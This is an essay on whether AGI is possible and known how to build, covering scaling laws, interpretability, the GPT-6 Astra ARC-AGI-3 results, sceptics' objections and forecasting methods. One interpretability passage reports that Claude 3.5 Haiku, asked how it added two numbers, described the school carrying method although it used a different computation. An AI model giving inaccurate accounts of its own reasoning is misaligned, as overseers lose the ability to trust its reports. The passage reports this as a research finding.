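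Even with a perfect forecast of the error, nobody could tell what a model will be able to do. The error is an average over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular ability. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard sum, and that a better model gives the right answer a 90 per cent chance where the old one gave it 10 per cent. The new model is much better at sums, but this improvement lowers the average error by only about 0.0002. The error is an even poorer guide to performance on long tasks, where a mistake at any step can mean failure. If every step must be right, raising the accuracy of each step from 90 to 99 per cent raises the chance of finishing a fifty-step task from about 0.5 per cent to about 60 per cent.

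Nobody could have predicted from the formula that Chinchilla would do better than Gopher in anatomy but not in machine learning. Chinchilla predicted every part of a large test collection of text better than Gopher did, including the mathematics. On a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, however, Hoffmann and colleagues found that it scored 14 percentage points higher than Gopher in anatomy, the same in machine learning, and five points lower in college mathematics. The drop in mathematics may be chance, since there are few questions per subject.

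Developers still find the error worth tracking. *AI #197*, a December 2026 commentary by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has shared the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a way to measure progress. (Perplexity expresses the error as a number of equally likely tokens, so Chinchilla's would be about 7.) He also judged that GPT-6.2 Astra, then the newest leading model, had become more intelligent but in many respects less useful. That is one user's opinion, but perplexity can't measure that kind of difference.

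### Making what nobody can explain

In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that AI developers do not understand how their own creations work, and are right to be concerned. When a model summarises a document, he said, nobody can say precisely why it chooses one word over another. In a November 2025 article on its research, OpenAI likewise acknowledged that its developers design the rules of training but not the resulting behaviour, and that training produces a web of connections no human can easily decipher. In January 2026 Anthropic conceded, in a description of the character it wants Claude to have, that it doesn't fully understand what Claude is.

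Interpretability researchers try to work out what trained networks are doing, and they have fully explained some very small ones. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network that had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. The network turned each number into an angle and combined the angles using formulas from trigonometry, a method nobody had given it. The researchers checked this explanation by removing the parts that did the trigonometry, and the network then gave wrong answers.

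Researchers have found partial explanations for larger models. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an intermediate step that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin, which showed that it had used the step to reach its answer. They also found that the model adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one that estimates the rough size of the total and one that works out the last digit. When asked how it did the sum, the model instead described the standard school method of carrying the one.

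So researchers do understand these systems in part. But Anthropic's researchers said that their method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a fraction of the computation. For its November 2025 work, OpenAI instead trained models to be easier to understand by fixing most of their connections at zero. Its researchers could pick out the few parts that record whether a piece of code opened with a single or a double quotation mark. Those models were far smaller and weaker than any the company sells.

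These gaps in understanding make it hard to know in advance what a new system will do. Developers who can't explain why a model has one ability can't calculate which change will give it another, so they usually find out by training the next model and testing it. This is the main reason insiders with much the same information can disagree about whether they already have a method for AGI.

### Altman's claim to know the method

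Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the clearest denial that the method for building AGI is still unknown. In his January post *Reflections*, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" in the traditional sense of the term. He also recalled that he and his colleagues had founded the company nine years earlier because they believed AGI was possible and wanted to figure out how to build it. By his account, OpenAI began, like McCarthy, by believing that AGI was possible but that the method was unknown, and had since given up the second belief.

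He didn't define AGI in the post. TIME presented his claim alongside the definition OpenAI has historically used, a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. That definition is demanding and hard to test.

Developers' progress since then supports him to some extent. They have kept improving their models with the methods they had in January 2025, large-scale training on text followed by training on scored problems. In spring 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer that new releases had gone from doing about 20 per cent of a person's tasks to about 80 per cent. He added that speech, images and text all came from what was basically one model with small adjustments. If one general procedure keeps extending to new tasks, it's reasonable to think it might extend to nearly all of them.

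A company can be confident without having a method. Altman stated no procedure that an outsider could examine, and OpenAI would have commercial reasons to keep one secret, so other people can judge his claim only by the results. Brockman's remarks also give some reason to doubt it. He described the company's next model as the result of two years of research and put himself "70 to 80% there" on AGI, according to R&D World. Someone who already had a complete method in January 2025 would have needed money and engineering, but perhaps less research. Altman could answer that the outline was settled and the research filled in the details, just as Fermi's group still had to find pure enough graphite after physicists had understood the chain reaction. But Fermi's group could measure whether neutrons were multiplying, while a scaling formula for prediction error does not measure how near a model is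 to AGI.

Most of the AAAI respondents who answered the question about scaling doubted that it would be enough, though they were judging earlier methods.

### Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Brockman closed the launch with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Bauschard, 2026, *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*). Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI in education, pointed out that this is a claim about how people will later divide up history, not a claim that Astra passed a test for AGI. Brockman went further in an interview, saying that he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived.

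Their best evidence is Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It tested Astra with two harnesses, which are programs that connect the model to the game and determine what it can carry over from one move to the next. The standard harness lets the model keep whatever notes it chooses to write. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

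| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The figure that spread was 99.9 per cent, often next to 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that this comparison mixes the two harnesses, a mistake the site's own launch coverage had made. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still a very large improvement. The article also reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

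OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which OpenAI published in July, describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning. The complaint has some merit, since a person playing a game doesn't forget her train of thought after every move. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI ought to manage with the standard harness, which gives it all the information it needs, and that only a shared harness allows a fair comparison between companies. It now reports both scores.

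Astra was also efficient. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions taken by those who finished each level. In the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Before launching the test, ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing much more trial and error than people even after they could solve the games. It acknowledges that this was wrong for the latest models.

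OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, approvingly quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". His claim covers only the benchmark. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it declined to call Astra AGI. It had warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. Most of what people learn to do lacks the fixed rules and definite goals of the benchmark's games.

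The AGI Society, an academic body, examined the claims a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. The society therefore checked Astra against a long list of tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. Some of the evidence is strong, such as OpenAI's reported 97.6 per cent on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. For the conversation test, the society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models, and it found that nobody had tried Astra on some of the other tests.

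The society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra only helped to check it. The result can be used as evidence that OpenAI is close to AGI, but not that Astra is AGI.

The same caution applies to Elon Musk's claim in November that undeniable superintelligence had arrived, which he posted after Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk didn't identify the model he meant or offer specific evidence in the post. A correct proof would show that a person and a model can together do mathematics that nobody had managed in 167 years, but not that the model can do most of what an ordinary person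 can.

### What sceptics think is missing

Yann LeCun answered Musk the same day. He wrote that he had just learned that superintelligence exists, "but we still don't have level 5 self-driving", meaning a car that can drive anywhere in any conditions without help. He added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and that robots can't match what an untrained eight-year-old does. His point is about learning as much as driving, because a method that needs far more experience than a teenager does may lack something important.

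Defenders of current methods can reply that the teenager has already spent 17 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do, so 20 hours is not all of the training. This only narrows the gap, since companies have collected far more than 17 years of driving. Defenders can also say that driving is a physical skill, and that a machine could match people on cognitive tasks without it. That reply works for the usual definition of AGI.

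Since 1998, Marcus has made a more general objection, that trained networks become unreliable outside the range of their training data. In a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025, he said that scaling laws are observations about a trend, like the steady improvement of computer chips, rather than properties of the universe, and that such trends end. He considered GPT-5 merely okay after three years of promises. He thinks the mind has many parts that work in different ways, so developers should combine networks with other kinds of program.

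He is right about the status of scaling laws, as the trouble with the Chinchilla constants shows. Astra is harder for him to explain. ARC Prize designed its games to be unfamiliar, so a system that could only repeat its training should have done badly on them, although developers can practise on similar games that ARC Prize has published. ARC Prize also found that Astra invented a compact notation for each game, recording the positions of objects and the order of the necessary moves. In a separate trial in which it could run code, it wrote a small library of tools for a maze game, including programs to find routes and predict where the guards would walk. Marcus could accurately say that the model succeeds by using explicit symbols, as he always recommended, and Sutton could just as accurately say that nobody built the symbols in.

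When Huang announced that AGI had arrived, Marcus responded with a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The two men would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following the plot of an unseen film, writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. Hardly anyone could do eight of them, so a machine might match people across most cognitive tasks and still fail this test.

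In 2024 François Chollet, who devised the original ARC test and co-founded ARC Prize, complained that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He is often quoted as a firm sceptic, and *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the complaint in October 2026. ARC Prize's post on Astra is probably a better guide to what he thinks now. Chollet reviewed the post before it appeared, and it calls the model "meaningful progress towards generalization" but denies that it is AGI.

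Ilya Sutskever, who helped start the current era as one of the three creators of the 2012 image network, was later OpenAI's chief scientist. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the years of simply scaling up were ending and that the field was returning to research, now with much bigger computers. He said that models generalise dramatically worse than people and that nobody has solved this problem. He expected a system that learns as well as a human in 5 to 20 years. He runs a company pursuing its own research ideas, so he has an interest in being right about the return to research, just as Altman has an interest in the opposite.

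Demis Hassabis has shortened his forecast for AGI while naming problems that developers still have to fix. He told Axios in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away. In October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he said two to three years. Yet that April he had said that models stop learning from experience when their training ends, lose track of information over long tasks, and reason inconsistently, so that a system able to solve hard mathematics may also make elementary mistakes. He has admitted that he uses some urgent language to make governments pay attention, which is a reason not to take his dates too literally.

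The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that engineers can deal with part of the memory problem without a new theory. Keeping Astra's reasoning between moves raised its score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent. But this helps only while the record lasts. Playing a game doesn't change Astra's parameters, so Astra doesn't become a better player the way a person does. Nobody has yet shown that better record-keeping can replace that kind of learning in a job that lasts years.

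### How much of the dispute is about words

Much of the disagreement would disappear if everyone had to say which definition they were using.

| What counts as AGI | Who has used it | Whether current systems qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended ability gained through language | Agüera y Arcas | Yes, for several years |
| An agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars | Huang, spring 2026 | Huang said yes before Astra's release |
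| Almost any intellectual task done on a computer, with uneven skill | Brockman, spring 2026 | Disputed |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Nobody has shown it |
| Acquiring any human skill as efficiently as a person | ARC Prize | Shown only for one kind of game |
| Eight of ten very demanding tasks | Marcus and Brundage | Nobody has shown it |

Huang's case is the clearest. By the definition he gave in the spring, AGI existed months before Astra, and he conceded at the time that the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia were zero. So in September he can't have been announcing that Astra had crossed a threshold, unless he had changed his definition without saying so.

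Agüera y Arcas has a serious argument for his generous definition. He told Musser that predicting the next word well requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so a system that masters language gains a much broader capacity. People are different, since brain damage can destroy someone's language and leave her able to do mathematics or play chess. If he is right, his argument explains why models trained on text can do so much. It leaves open whether training on text can also give them the abilities they lack, which Bach and Goertzel would want to see before calling a system AGI.

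It is uncertain whether Astra in fact meets Brockman's definition. OpenAI reports that it scores 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer as a person does, and 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which uses typed commands. These are high scores on hard tests, but they are some way short of "almost any" task. Without knowing how ordinary office workers would do on the same tests, one can't say whether they would fail at the same tasks.

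Other disagreements would remain even if everyone defined AGI the same way. Hassabis and Sutskever both think that current models learn worse than people in some important way, but their estimates of how long this will take to fix may differ by as much as a factor of ten. Altman's claim implies that developers can close the gap with methods they already have, while LeCun thinks they need different ones. One of them is mistaken about what training can produce. Because nobody can yet predict a model's abilities from its size and data, the only way to find out who is wrong is to build the next systems and see whether they keep what they learn.

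## Whether the two claims are coherent together

Until somebody builds artificial general intelligence, people have to decide how strongly to believe each claim on the evidence they have. They don't need to be certain of either one, but their degrees of belief have to be consistent with each other.

### Degrees of belief along the chain

If anyone knows a method for building AGI, then a method can be found, and if a method can be found, AGI is possible. A statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it, because it is true in all the same cases and perhaps in others. So AGI being possible is at least as probable as a method being findable, which is at least as probable as someone already knowing one.

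Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher gives a 98 per cent chance that AGI is possible in principle, a 78 per cent chance that people could find a method this century, and a 5 per cent chance that somebody has one now. These estimates are coherent because they divide into four cases whose probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

| Case | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody already has a method | 5% |
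| Nobody has a method, but people could find one this century | 73% |
| AGI is possible, but people can't find a method this century | 20% |
| AGI is impossible | 2% |

The claim "AGI is possible, but nobody knows how to build it" covers the two middle cases, so she should give it a probability of 93 per cent. A perfect proof that AGI is possible would hardly change her other opinions, because it would only remove the last row and raise her 78 per cent to 78/98, or just under 80 per cent. She already accepts almost everything that can be inferred from universal computers and brains, and most of her remaining doubt is about whether people can find the method.

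Suppose someone gives a 70 per cent chance that AGI is possible and a 78 per cent chance that it is findable. By his own figures, 78 pence is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if AGI is findable, and 70 pence for one that pays £1 if it is possible. A bookmaker can sell him the first ticket, buy the second from him, and keep the 8 pence difference. The bookmaker can't lose that money, because if AGI is findable it is also possible, and the two payments cancel. Such bets would be hard to settle in practice, but the example shows why the figures are incoherent.

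People can also believe each claim without being justified in believing both together. If someone thinks it 60 per cent likely that AGI is possible and 60 per cent likely that nobody knows how to build it, he gives a 40 per cent chance that somebody does know. AGI must be possible if somebody knows how to build it, so that leaves only a 20 per cent chance that it is possible and nobody knows how. He thinks it 80 per cent likely that either somebody knows how or AGI is impossible.

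It would be hard to justify lowering the researcher's 5 per cent to zero, because "nobody knows how" is a claim about everyone, including people at companies that publish little, and her ignorance is direct evidence about only one person. Somebody might also have a method without being able to tell that it works, as Gallager's readers had a nearly ideal code without being able to tell how good it was.

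### Knowing that and knowing how

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is so from knowing *how* to do something, most fully in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Someone can recite the rules and maxims of chess and still play badly, and a good player may be unable to explain what she does. Ryle argued that skill can't consist in consulting facts before acting, because consulting facts is itself something people do well or badly. Doing it skillfully would require consulting further facts, and so on without end.

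This seems to explain why the two claims fit together. Researchers know that AGI is possible but don't know how to build it, just as a person can know that people ride bicycles without being able to ride one. The comparison is only partly right, because a beginner on a bicycle needs practice that reading can't replace, while AI researchers may lack something that could be written down, such as which details of a brain matter, or the single great idea that Deutsch thinks is missing. If it were published, other competent people could learn it within days, as physicists learned of fission.

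In that case researchers are ignorant of a fact, because they know that some method works but not which one. Similarly, a detective who knows only that one of twelve guests took the necklace lacks a fact rather than a skill. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that all knowing how is knowledge of facts, because knowing how to do something is knowing, of some way of doing it, that it is a way to do it. Philosophers still disagree about whether this account is right for skills such as riding a bicycle, but it suits a missing algorithm quite well.

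Some of what is missing may still be skill in Ryle's sense. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser, and found that none had succeeded from written instructions alone. They needed contact with people who had already built one. Training a very large network also takes much skill, so someone could publish a correct recipe for AGI that most readers couldn't follow.

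Ryle's distinction fits better the other way round. In his sense, people already know how to be intelligent, because they act intelligently every day, but they don't know the facts about how they do it. Deutsch made much the same point in the essay that the Oxford Martin School published, where he wrote that only a brain can understand why there are infinitely many prime numbers, but no brain is close to knowing what brains do to achieve this.

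### Predicting a discovery that nobody has made

If "possible" means that people will find a way, there is a serious argument that the two claims undermine each other. Karl Popper gave its general form in the preface to the 1957 edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*. He argued that new knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can scientifically predict what people will discover later, because anyone who did would have discovered it already. So nobody can predict history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. Popper exempted other social predictions, such as an economist's claim about what will happen under stated conditions.

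In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argued that predicting a radically new concept is incoherent, not merely hard, because the prediction has to contain the concept. In his example, someone in the Stone Age predicts that people will invent the wheel within ten years. When his companion asks what a wheel is, he describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. In describing the wheel he has invented it, so no one can invent it later. Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, an outline of the book for students, adds that people can often explain an innovation afterwards, but that this doesn't show they could have predicted it.

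Applied to AGI, the objection is that anyone who says nobody knows how to build it admits that its arrival depends on a discovery nobody has made. If that discovery is a new concept, nobody can describe it yet, so nobody can judge how hard it will be to find or whether people can find it at all. An engineer can estimate how long a bridge will take because she knows the steps, but nobody knows the steps for building AGI. The less people know about the method, the less justified they are in predicting that somebody will find it. The objection doesn't apply to the claim that AGI is possible in principle, because that claim isn't a prediction.

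The usual reply is that one can predict a discovery without predicting its content. MacIntyre's prophet could have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move a heavy load than dragging it, without mentioning a rim or a hub. People similarly describe AGI by what it would do, and they already have the concept of general intelligence because they have met other people.

Mathematics provides examples of such predictions being reasonable. AI Impacts studied how long notable conjectures stay open, and Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, reports the result as a chance of about 1 in 170 that mathematicians will resolve a given conjecture in the next year. Someone with a list of 170 open conjectures should therefore expect about one to be resolved in that time, and if the conjectures are independent, the chance of at least one resolution is 63 per cent. The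 forecaster can make these estimates without knowing how any of the proofs will go. MacIntyre's view allows for this, since according to the outline he counted statistical regularities among the predictable parts of social life.

So predicting a discovery can be coherent, but it takes evidence, and a forecast about a long list is much weaker evidence about any single item on it. A particular conjecture might be false, or true but impossible for anyone to prove. To predict that people will find a particular thing, a forecaster needs reason to think that it exists and that their search will reach it. To predict when they will find it, she also needs either a measure of how far the search has left to go or a record of similar searches. The search for the next prime number meets these conditions because it is certain to succeed within a known limit.

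The brain is good evidence that AGI is possible, and companies are devoting enormous resources to finding a way to build it. But nobody has an agreed measure of how much work remains, and MacIntyre's objection still partly applies. If AGI requires a concept that nobody has yet, nobody can examine that concept to judge how hard it will be to find. Forecasters have to rely on the record of other searches.

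People have often guessed wrong about what others will come to know. The Philosopher, a magazine, surveys such guesses to show how much people err, starting with Jonathan Swift's mockery of scientists in *Gulliver's Travels* (1726). One of the follies Swift invented, as satire rather than a forecast, was a frame of words on turning blocks that let an ignorant person write books on philosophy, law and mathematics.

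### An unknown number of insights

Suppose that AGI needs one more insight, and that researchers have a 3 per cent chance of finding it in any given year. The chance that they find it within 24 years is 1 minus the chance that they fail 24 times in a row:

1 − 0.97^24 = 0.52

Now suppose that AGI needs two insights, that researchers find at most one a year, and that the chance of finding one is still 3 per cent. They fail if they find none in 24 years, or if they find exactly one, which could happen in any of the 24 years:

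1 − 0.97^24 − 24 × 0.03 × 0.97^23 = 0.16

With three insights the chance drops to about 3 per cent. A forecaster who knew the yearly rate exactly, but not whether one insight or three were missing, couldn't tell whether AGI within 24 years was slightly more likely than not or very unlikely. If she thought one, two and three equally likely, she would average the results and say 24 per cent. That figure would mostly reflect her ignorance of what was missing, though it would look like considered doubt about AGI.

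She would also need the rate, which nobody has measured. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson looked for a way to set one without claiming to know what AGI requires. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who hears once a year how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has yet built AGI. He then asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

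He starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of *N* days. Laplace assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise and treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the outset, which gives a chance of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). By 2020 AI researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years, so by this rule the chance of failing again was 65/66 the next year, 66/67 the year after, and so on. Multiplying these chances over 16 years gives an 80 per cent chance of continued failure and a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

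Davidson rejects that answer. The same rule would have given researchers an even chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten, although ambitious projects almost never succeed so fast. In his version the forecaster chooses the chance for the first year, 1 in *N*. In the form he mostly uses, the chance for the next year, after *n* years of failure, is

1 / (*N* + *n*)

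Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson's central choice is 300, so the yearly chance starts at 1 in 300 and falls to 1 in 364 after 64 failures. That gives about a 4 per cent chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036, and 6 per cent over 24 years. At the invented rate of 3 per cent a year, the chance over 24 years is 52 per cent.

The formula also shows how much past failures should lower the estimated chance of success. With Laplace's rule, 64 failures cut the yearly chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 66. With *N* at 300, they cut it by less than a fifth, because someone who expected a long search would have expected many failures. Davidson concludes that anyone who gave AGI much less than a 5 per cent chance by 2036 must have been relying mainly on a belief, held before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

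The result then depends on *N*. Davidson chose it by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to do, and he considers the most relevant to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. After adjusting for the failures that such a list leaves out, he gets first-year chances from 1 in 300 to an optimistic 1 in 50. He also derives an upper limit of 1 in 130 from the rarity of inventions that transform society. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and says reasonable people could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

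He then tried counting growth in the number of researchers, or in computing power, instead of years. Both were increasing fast, so these versions put more of the search in the near future and gave 8 and 15 per cent by 2036, respectively. His overall estimate was 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100, with plausible choices giving 1 to 18 per cent for 2036.

A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the report, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone its probability, and called the result useless. Davidson's partial answer is that if one sets the chance for the first twenty years as a whole, it hardly matters whether a trial lasts a month or a year. He also tried models in which AGI needs several steps in order, and after a few decades their yearly chances were within a factor of two of his own. But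 the reader is right that nobody can measure the starting chance.

A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's announcement of the work, suggested a good test, which is to apply the same reasoning to mind reading, a medical technology that extends life indefinitely, and accurate forecasting more than ten years ahead. If the reasoning predicted many such breakthroughs, it would be flawed. Davidson makes a similar check in the report. He supposes that scientists were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020 and expects, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive within a decade. This is one reason he keeps the first-year chance of AGI below 1 in 100.

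His method largely avoids Popper's and MacIntyre's objections, since it assumes nothing about the content of the missing discovery. It does assume that AGI belongs with feasible technologies, and the evidence that AGI is possible supports that assumption. Without such evidence, the method would give a field devoted to perpetual motion the same yearly chance of success.

The method's main weakness is that it ignores how capable AI systems are. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. After five years of rapid progress, it may make them too low. Forecasters should treat his 8 per cent as a starting point and revise it based on what trained systems have done since.

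### From "possible" to "soon"

In ordinary speech, "possible" often means possible with what we have. Someone who asks whether it is possible to get to Leeds by noon wants to know whether they can do it with the transport available, not whether the laws of physics allow it. This may be why people who accept that AGI is possible so easily come to expect it soon.

Davidson began with a 90 per cent chance that AGI is possible, and his central estimate was a 20 per cent chance that it will arrive by 2100. These two figures are consistent. Complete certainty that AGI is possible would raise the 20 per cent to less than 25. Someone arguing for an early date needs evidence of a high chance of AGI arriving in any given year, such as steady improvement in trained systems, rather than further proof that the brain is a physical object.

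### From "nobody knows how" to "far off"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized the opposite mistake in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Heads of AI laboratories were writing that AGI was decades away, and one of their main reasons was that they didn't know how to build it with the technology of the time.

Yudkowsky's title refers to a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky thinks each student in a group was waiting to see whether the others were worried. He argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people act on it because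 everyone hears it and nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that no event short of a working AGI would serve as a fire alarm for AI.

He argues that not seeing how to build something feels the same whether the invention is fifty years away or two. Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi knew more than almost anybody, and both badly underestimated how close they were. Progress depends on what the best-informed people know, so an average researcher's ignorance is even weaker evidence of how far away an invention is. Three months before his first reactor ran, Fermi could see how to build it, while physicists outside the project might still have thought it decades away.

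Researchers also judge difficulty by their present tools. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how many years back one would have to go for a graduate student today to match, in a week, anything the whole field could do with neural networks at that time. The most common answer was five years. A researcher who spends months on a difficult result can therefore be right about how hard it is now and still learn little about how hard it will be later.

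Yudkowsky also doubted that the confident sceptics had any model of progress. At a conference where most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. He thought people who felt able to rule out AGI for decades ought to have had many such predictions ready. After a silence, one panellist suggested a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another suggested a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can use common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50 to 60 per cent, and within months a paper reported about 70 per cent. The prediction seems to have held for its two years, but by the end of 2019 a program had passed 90 per cent.

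One reader replied that his argument wasn't probabilistic enough, since a lack of visible signs is still weak evidence that AGI isn't close. This is correct, but Fermi's example shows how limited that evidence is. If the best-informed people usually see how to do something only a few months before they succeed, their not seeing how to build AGI is evidence against success next month, but very little evidence against success in five years.

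In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a MetaFilter discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, a reader objected that AI has had the opposite problem and has been ten years away for longer than he had been alive. This is a fair complaint about Yudkowsky's examples, which were inventions that arrived. Fusion would have suggested the opposite. The objection shows that hopeful researchers have been unreliable too, but it doesn't justify inferring from our ignorance that AGI is far off.

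A forecast can keep putting an event the same number of years away without being mistaken. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is twenty rolls, and it is still twenty just before the roll that succeeds. Similarly, if AGI needed a single insight with a 3 per cent chance each year, a perfect forecaster would say every January that AGI had an even chance of arriving within about 23 years, including the January before it arrived. So people who have kept placing AGI about twenty years ahead weren't necessarily reasoning badly. But nobody knows the true rate, and someone who started with 3 per cent should have lowered it as the years passed without success. An unchanged forecast therefore becomes more suspicious over time.

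Events since 2017 have mostly gone as Yudkowsky expected. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an introductory article, observes that people had proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was imminent, and that machines reached these milestones without any general agreement that it was. Yudkowsky's earlier explanation was that people don't know how much thinking a task takes, and machines tend to do first the tasks whose difficulty people most overestimated. A success is therefore partly evidence that the task was easier than it looked. The argument over Astra suggests that he was, if anything, too optimistic, because people can't agree even on whether a running system is an AGI.

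Not knowing how to build artificial general intelligence should widen a forecast of when it will arrive, in both directions. McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years was reasonable for someone who didn't know what was missing, but such a person doesn't know enough to say "not for fifty years."

### Whether failure could count against possibility

Popper pointed out that no search can refute a bare claim that something exists, because the thing may be somewhere nobody has looked. "Some machine would be generally intelligent" is such a claim. A sceptic may suspect that people are so sure of it because no failure to build one could prove them wrong.

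Failure to build AGI lowers the probability that it is possible, but not by much. Take the researcher who thought it 98 per cent likely that AGI is possible and 78 per cent likely that people could find a method this century. Suppose that people search until 2100, that they would find a method if one could be found by then, and that they fail. This rules out the case she thought 78 per cent likely. Of the remaining 22 percentage points, 20 belong to the case where AGI is possible but out of reach this century and 2 to the case where it is impossible. Her confidence that AGI is possible should therefore fall from 98 per cent to 20/22, or about 91 per cent. Similarly, in Davidson's yearly model, 64 years of failure raise an initial 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible to only about 12 per cent.

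It is not dishonest to keep believing that artificial general intelligence is possible after an attempt to build it fails. A man who can't find his keys in the kitchen concludes that they are in another room, not that he never had any. His failure is mainly evidence against the claim that the keys were in the kitchen, which is what made him expect to find them there.

People can still abuse the distinction. Someone who wrongly predicts AGI within twenty years can reasonably fall back on saying that it is at least possible. But he can't then predict it within another twenty years with the same confidence, because the failure should have lowered his estimate of how fast researchers make such discoveries. And if rapid progress would make him more confident that AGI is possible, a long period without progress has to make him less confident, at least slightly.

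A test of the grounds for the belief would be more informative than another failed attempt to build AGI. Suppose biologists measured everything in a roundworm's 302 neurons that could matter under known physics and simulated it, but the simulated worm didn't behave like a real one. If they could rule out mistakes in the measurements or the simulation, the result would be evidence that nervous systems do something no program reproduces, which would badly damage Deutsch's argument.

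Even then, as with Penrose's undiscovered physics, AGI might be possible in principle. A person can reasonably give this claim a probability of 98 per cent mainly because it is so weak. It could be true even if the machine were not a digital computer and nobody could afford to build it.
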